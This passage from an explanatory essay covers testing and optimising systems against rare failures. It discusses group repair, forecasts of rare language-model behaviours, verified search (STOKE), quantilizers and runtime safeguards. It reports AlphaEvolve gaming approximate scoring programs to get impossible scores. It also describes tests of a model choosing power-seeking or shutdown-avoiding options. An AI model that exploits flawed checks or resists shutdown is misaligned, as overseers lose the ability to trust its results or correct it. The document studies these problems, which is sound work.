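Many fuzzers don't choose their inputs independently, because they create them by altering earlier inputs that reached new code. Böhme ran one such fuzzer, AFL, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were still reasonably accurate, and they improved as the fuzzer tried more inputs. But they give the probability that the *fuzzer* will find something new. A customer uses the program differently, and an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that make it fail.

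### Repairing failures in groups

If a single repair can remove many related failures, rare failures are much less of a problem. Suppose Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise fall into 100 groups, each with a common cause. Surprises from each group would then occur about ten times in a billion miles, so the testers could find and remove all the causes without ever seeing most of the kinds.

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, model the difference this makes. A system starts with M failures, and each round of use brings up one of the M situations at random. If the system still fails there, the developers succeed in repairing it with probability p. When s failures remain, the chance of removing one in the next round is ps/M, so the next successful repair takes an average of M/(ps) rounds. Adding up these waits, from M remaining failures down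 to one, gives

(M/p) × H_M, where H_M = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M

If the failures instead form K equal groups, and the developers repair a whole group with probability p′, the average is (K/p′) × H_K.

Repairing 1,000 failures one by one takes about 14,970 rounds when p = 0.5. Repairing them in 100 groups of ten takes about 2,075 rounds when p′ = 0.25. Group repair is therefore about seven times as fast, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed. By the same formulas, it would still be slightly faster if only 3.5% of attempts succeeded.

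The last few failures take most of the time to repair. When developers repair failures one by one, the first 500 take about 1,385 rounds and the last ten take about 5,860. Stopping before the last ten would be sensible for many products, because together they cause only 1% of the original problems, but it is harder to justify when a single failure can kill somebody.

Failures that developers have seen but not yet repaired also accumulate. The paper's formulas imply that this backlog peaks at about 250 when developers work one by one and about 96 when they work in groups.

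The model makes several simplifying assumptions:

- There are finitely many failures.
- Every failure is equally likely to come up.
- The failures divide evenly into groups, and each belongs to only one.
- A repair never introduces a new fault or brings back an old one.

Chang and colleagues say that assuming equal exposure and no new faults favours both strategies equally. But the assumption of no new faults may favour group repairs more, because a broad change to a system has more chances to break something else.

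The developers also have to recognise what the failures have in common. Chang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that was involved in a fatal crash with a parked fire engine in 2023 and a similar incident near a parked school bus in 2025. They think a repair aimed at public service vehicles in general would have prevented the second incident. The connection is easy to see in hindsight. The example is only an illustration, because they infer from a lack of reports of later fire-engine crashes that the system was repaired for fire engines alone. They list identifying such groups automatically as an open problem. They accept that repairing failures one at a time may be good enough if the failures have little in common or if group repairs are vastly harder.

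### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

A language model may refuse every dangerous request in a test of a thousand prompts and still comply with one after release, when millions of people use it. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the answer shows a chosen behaviour, such as providing instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Even if no answer in the test shows the behaviour, some prompts will have a higher probability of producing it than others.

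The highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test sample. They justify it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

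In one experiment, researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small samples of these prompts to forecast the highest probability in much larger samples. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes and models, the figure was 72%.

Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the values for all the prompts instead of just the highest ones.

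Another experiment looked at behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts (standing instructions that set a model's role) and measured how often it chose the unwanted option in multiple-choice questions. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the test sample had made the unwanted choice the more likely one. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does on a real task.

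Prompts that are each very unlikely to cause harm can together pose a large risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

This is a useful advance on reporting that a test found no failures. But a factor of ten is a wide margin, and Jones and colleagues only checked forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as in the test. They also assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, although people who want to misuse a model may change their prompts when it refuses. Somebody has to choose which behaviour to measure in advance, so the method helps with untried prompts but not with harms that nobody measures.

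### When the next search changes the system

All these estimates depend on the tests resembling actual use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they know of no method for converting a result from one environment to the other. A company can often make its tests resemble actual use fairly well by drawing them from records of earlier use, at least until its customers start using the product for something new.

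The estimates also hold only if the system stays the same, or changes only through repairs that affect nothing else. Each new round of optimisation breaks this condition. Suppose the sorting company finds 12 types of failure that appear exactly once in 10,000 tests, adds tests for them and runs the search again. The search may return a completely different program that fails in other ways and at other rates, and the estimate of 0.0012 would then apply only to the old program.

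The company could test every winner on new random lists. If it allows for up to 100 rounds and wants to be 95% sure that it never accepts a program that fails on more than 1 in 1,000 lists, each winner has to pass about 7,600 new lists. The total is at most 760,000 lists, which a sorting program can handle easily. For a self-driving car, a new test could mean driving another billion miles after every round.

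Engineers in other fields reduce this burden by changing a trusted design only a little at a time, so most of the evidence about the old version still applies to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini think this works less well for software, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Nothing keeps an optimiser's changes small unless the score or the rules of the search require it. For example, the evolved program that assigns language models to GPUs used a different method from the human-written one, so years of reliable service from the original would be very weak evidence about its replacement.

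## Proofs, and limits on how hard the system is optimised

An estimate of one program's failure rate is of little use once the next search replaces that program. If a computer can produce proofs, the sorting company can avoid this problem by requiring a new proof for every winning program. A proof also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Other replies keep the test suite as it is and weaken the search, or add safeguards that act while the finished system is running.

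### A verifier that supplies the tests

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes how *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* fills gaps that a programmer has left in a mostly written program. A synthesiser looks for a way to fill the gaps that works on every input collected so far. A verifier then searches for an input on which the completed program is wrong. If it finds one, that input joins the collection and the synthesiser tries again.

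Lecture slides by Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye give the small example of a program that has to double a whole number x, with x + x as the specification. The programmer suspects that shifting the binary digits of x to the left will work, but leaves the number of places blank for a synthesiser to fill in. Suppose that numbers have 32 bits and the first test is x = 0. Shifting zero by any distance gives zero, so the synthesiser may propose five places. The verifier finds that this turns 1 into 32 instead of 2. With x = 1 as a second test, only a shift of one place passes, and the verifier confirms that it is right for all 4.3 billion inputs.

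In the notation of University of Washington course notes, the task is to find an e such that φ(x, P[e](x)) holds for every x, where e fills the gaps in the program P and φ is the specification. The synthesiser considers only a finite list of inputs, and the verifier checks whether the specification holds for every input.

This is the test-and-fix loop with a finder that misses nothing, so it never stops at a faulty program. It can still be slow, since the thousand programs with one fault each could need a thousand rounds. Aldrich and colleagues also note that the verifier usually covers a bounded set of inputs rather than every input. If the sorting company's verifier covered only lists of up to ten numbers, it would approve the program that stops at ten.

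### A search for speed that has to pass a proof

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, put a verifier into a search much like the sorting company's. Their tool, STOKE, rewrites short pieces of machine code to make them faster. It works as follows:

1. STOKE runs the original code on 32 random inputs and records the results.
2. It changes a candidate at random, for example by replacing one instruction or swapping two. The candidate's cost depends on how many bits of its results are wrong and, in a later phase, on its estimated running time. STOKE keeps every change that lowers the cost and some that raise it.
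3. When a candidate gets every bit right, a theorem prover looks for a starting state of the machine from which the candidate and the original would give different results.
4. If the prover finds one, STOKE adds it as a new test. If none exists, the candidate is equivalent to the original.

The prover alone could not guide the search. It completed fewer than 100 checks a second, while STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests a second. The prover's yes-or-no answer also would not show whether the search was getting closer to a correct program.

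Schkufza and colleagues report that STOKE needed few counterexamples before its tests predicted well whether the prover would accept a program. One likely reason is that each test compares whole results. A candidate program with a single 64-bit result has to match 2,048 bits over 32 tests, and a wrong program will rarely do that by chance.

STOKE found a new version of a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It ran 1.6 times as fast as the code produced by gcc, a standard compiler, at its highest optimisation setting, and slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand. The new code used a different algorithm, but the proof still applied because it depends only on what the two programs compute.

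The score sometimes misdirected the search. One task was to round a number up to the next power of two. The right answer contains a single 1 among its binary digits, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test, and STOKE never found a correct program from scratch. Because STOKE required a proof before accepting a program, the misleading score wasted search effort but did not produce a faulty program. STOKE still found fast code for this task when it started from the original code.

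Relying on proof limits STOKE to a narrow range of programs. Its prover can't handle loops, which any program needs to sort lists of unlimited length. In code that doubles every number in a linked list, STOKE could improve only the instructions inside the loop, and the result was slower than gcc's. The prover also relies on a simplifying assumption about how the code addresses part of its memory.

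### How AlphaEvolve exploited its checkers

Most checkers do not prove that a result is correct, even in mathematics. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs with a language model, on 67 mathematical problems. Success usually had an exact definition, but the scoring programs often only approximated it. The researchers observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found places where the approximation was wrong.

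In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, the score depended on an integral, which the checker calculated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always arrived at a highly irregular one that received an impossibly high score. They did not go back to this problem, but they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. A computer can integrate these functions exactly, apart from rounding, so an irregular shape would no longer inflate the score.

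They did repair the checker in a problem about how small the share of triangles in a large network can be at each possible density of connections. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph. The checker joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and smaller areas scored better.

The area fell below the smallest mathematically possible value. The true curve bulges upwards in places, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the straight lines between them cut off the bulges. For example, as the density of connections rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the smallest possible density of triangles rises from 0 to 2/9. At the midpoint, a straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119.

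The researchers replaced the straight lines with a proven bound. If C(ρ) is the smallest triangle density at connection density ρ, then for any higher density ρ′,

C(ρ) ≤ C(ρ′) ≤ C(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ).

Each network therefore sets a valid upper limit at every other density, drawn as a flat line to the left of its point and a line of slope 3 to the right. At the halfway point in the example, the two networks now give an upper limit of 0.222. This limit is much too high but valid, and AlphaEvolve could lower it only by finding better networks. The search then converged to the correct curve.

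Other repairs depended on the problem:

- For a question related to how densely spheres can be packed, the researchers used exact fractions instead of rounded decimals, which made the checker slower but more reliable.
- When they looked for cylinders that all touch one another, they counted contacts only inside a cube with sides of 100, because nearly parallel cylinders could exploit rounding errors far away.
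- For polynomials whose size should vary little around a circle, the checker looked at a limited number of points during the search. The researchers checked the final results at more points.
- In an arrangement of 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, they reduced the overlaps until they were small enough for a mathematical argument to guarantee an exact arrangement nearby.

One of AlphaEvolve's results was formally proved. It was a general construction for a problem about sets of points that contain a line in every direction. A second AI system wrote a proof, and a third translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This worked in three dimensions, but the researchers had to check the proofs for four and five dimensions by hand.

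The researchers could recognise the impossible scores because earlier mathematics had established what was possible. On an open question, a score that is slightly too good would look like a discovery. A surprising score can also be real. In another problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what the researchers believed because the researchers had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. They revised their conjecture, and another mathematician later proved it. Distinguishing a discovery from an exploit requires a second check that does not have the same gap as the first.

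### What a proof leaves out

In mathematics, the statement to prove is usually what people care about, but in software somebody has to write the specification. If the sorting company specifies only that the output must be in order, a verifier will approve a program that returns an empty list or leaves readable copies of customers' lists, because such a program can meet that specification for all possible inputs.

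STOKE's prover compares only the results that later code will read. It does not check running time, which matters in encryption because attackers can sometimes work out a secret key from small timing differences. A search for faster code might well introduce such differences, and the proof would still be valid.

Even when a specification is right, the proof may also rest on false assumptions. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that had computer-checked proofs and were each designed to run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, which arose because the proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly about the points where verified code met unverified code. They then built a testing toolkit for those points that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The systems still needed testing, but the proofs showed where to concentrate it.

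### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof from software to AI systems that act in the world. In its approach, a *world model* describes how the AI's surroundings behave, a *safety specification* sets out which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

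The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen. Suppose the model for a driverless car allows pedestrians to move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. A proof would then cover someone who drops a bag and turns back, or walks backwards into the road, without anyone having listed these cases. It would not cover a cyclist doing 8 metres a second. Allowing for higher speeds would cover the cyclist, but might make the car too cautious to be useful.

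A broad specification can also cover failures that no one anticipated. A broad check in a test can catch the readable copies, but only on the inputs tried. A proof that the program changes nothing on the computer except its output would rule them out for every input, if the proof's model of the computer includes the file system.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive guarantees. Even with such rules, he argues, getting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very difficult.

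A margin for error partly answers this, because a cautious model can be inaccurate and still support a valid guarantee. But the engineers have to know that the errors are on the cautious side. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a billion if the model is sound, and the engineers are 99% sure that it is. They can conclude only that the chance is no more than about 1%. The search may also raise the risk by favouring plans that the model wrongly rates as safe, as AlphaEvolve favoured functions that the checker integrated wrongly.

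The objection matters little for a sorting program on a computer that its owners understand well, but much more for an AI that advises governments or designs medicines, because hardly anyone could say which effects the model should include.

### Picking at random from the best 1%

Another approach is to assume that the score will miss something and to limit how hard the search optimises the score. Jessica Taylor proposed this in a paper on *quantilizers*. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives her example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash.

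A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution D, such as the actions that careful people would take, each with its usual probability. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under D. With q = 1, it imitates D. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under D.

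With q = 0.01, the quantilizer ignores the lower-scoring 99% of the distribution, so each remaining action becomes up to 100 times as likely as before. In general, if Q(a) is the probability that it picks action a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Let c(a) be any cost of the action that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the trusted distribution. If an action drawn from that distribution has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing some failure, an action chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. The table lists the limit for other values of q.

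| Chance of failure under the trusted distribution | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The limit covers wrong answers, readable files and even harms that no one has identified, which no test suite can match. The limit also directly weakens premise 2. If 1 in 10,000 passing programs has a fault that makes it the fastest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of picking one, compared with 63% for keeping the fastest of 10,000 programs.

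Taylor's rule is also the best of its kind. To keep expected harm within 1/q times its ordinary level, however harm is measured, a method must not make any action more than 1/q times as likely as before. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

It is hard to find a distribution that deserves the trust. The sorting company could take programs from a language model that imitates human programmers, but it would need to know how often those programs do something harmful. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000,000 at 95% confidence, it would have to examine about three million of them and find no harm. It could not do this for harms that nobody has thought of, because it would not know what to look for. The limit covers those harms too, but the company would need some other reason to believe they are rare,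 such as long experience with similar programs.

Quantilizers also give up performance. The same arithmetic applies to rare successes, so if one program in a million uses a much better new algorithm, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. It would have been very unlikely to find STOKE's multiplication routine. Some searches also lost most of their gains under AIChilles, but a quantilizer usually passes over rare good programs without having found anything wrong with them.

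Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Suppose an AI agent makes three successive decisions, each with q = 0.01. A particular sequence of decisions can become a million (100 × 100 × 100) times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a failure that ordinarily has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance could become certain. The same can happen if engineers use the best 1% from one round as the trusted distribution for the next, as they might in a test-and-fix loop. To prevent this, they would have to set a single q for the whole plan or the whole series of rounds.

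It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer for a modern AI system. In a reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of making AIs averse to risk says that how to train one is an open problem. Developers who train language models on human ratings often penalise drift from the original model for a similar purpose. But the usual penalty limits only the average drift. It can leave a few actions far more than 100 times as likely as before, so the 1/q guarantee does not follow.

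### Recognising trouble while the system is running

Safeguards in operation accept that some failures will get through. They have to recognise trouble and respond before it does serious harm.

Discussing driverless taxis in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman (2026) defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. Many edge cases are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross and then go. But if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. A detector that looks for strange objects would find none in either scene.

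Koopman thinks there are too many edge cases for companies to collect them all, and that training on a known one does not always work. He cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's driverless taxis to stop for school buses. This is worse than the situation described in premise 3, where a repair at least removes the fault that prompted it.

Companies therefore have people on call whom the car can contact when it is unsure, for instance about the colour of a traffic light. In Koopman's view, these remote assistants are essential to safety, and driverless taxis are not viable for general use without them. He sets out four conditions for the arrangement to work:

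- The car has to recognise that it needs help.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, which may include what happened before the call.
- The assistant needs enough time and control over the car to resolve it.
- The assistant has to make the right decision, because the car usually can't correct a wrong one.

Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise every million miles, and each of the four conditions holds in 99% of cases, independently of the others. All four hold about 96% of the time, which leaves one unresolved surprise about every 25 million miles. To reduce that to one every 100 million miles, each condition would have to hold about 99.75% of the time. In practice, the conditions are probably not independent, because a scene that is hard for the car to interpret may also be hard for a person who has just joined by video.

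The first condition is the hardest to meet. Koopman says that machine learning tends to be over-confident in edge cases. If the car does not request help, no assistant looks at the scene, and the other three conditions make no difference. The car then acts in a situation it was not prepared for, and may come through safely or fail spectacularly.

Optimisation can make these misses more common. Assistants cost money, so a company must limit how many it employs to make a profit. If it trains its cars with a score that penalises every call for help, the search will favour cars that cope well alone, but also overconfident cars that fail to call when they need help. The detector needs its own tests, including cases where the right response is to ask for help, and these tests will have gaps too.

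One way to rely less on the system's own judgement is to monitor what it does. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design that pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers understand thoroughly. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but the simple one takes over if the machine gets close to a state from which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe. This works without anyone knowing why the complex controller went wrong, so it protects against unanticipated faults, including any that an optimiser introduced.

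The engineers have to know which states are safe and which the simple controller can handle. This is easier for a machine whose movements follow known equations than for a taxi in traffic, where even stopping can be dangerous. The switch also reacts only to what its sensors measure.

Releasing a system in stages limits the damage from failures the detectors miss. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, and the company first sends 1% of them to the new version. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests will appear about ten times on the first day, and the company can withdraw the new version before it handles the other 99%. A failure that occurs once in a million requests has about a 10% chance of appearing that day. After a full release, it would happen about ten times a day.

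Someone still has to notice the failure, and harm that takes years to appear would go undetected at every stage. Some failures also depend on the size of the system. Koopman warns that a power cut could leave many driverless taxis needing help at once, with too few assistants to answer them. A trial with a few dozen cars would not show this, even if it included a power cut.
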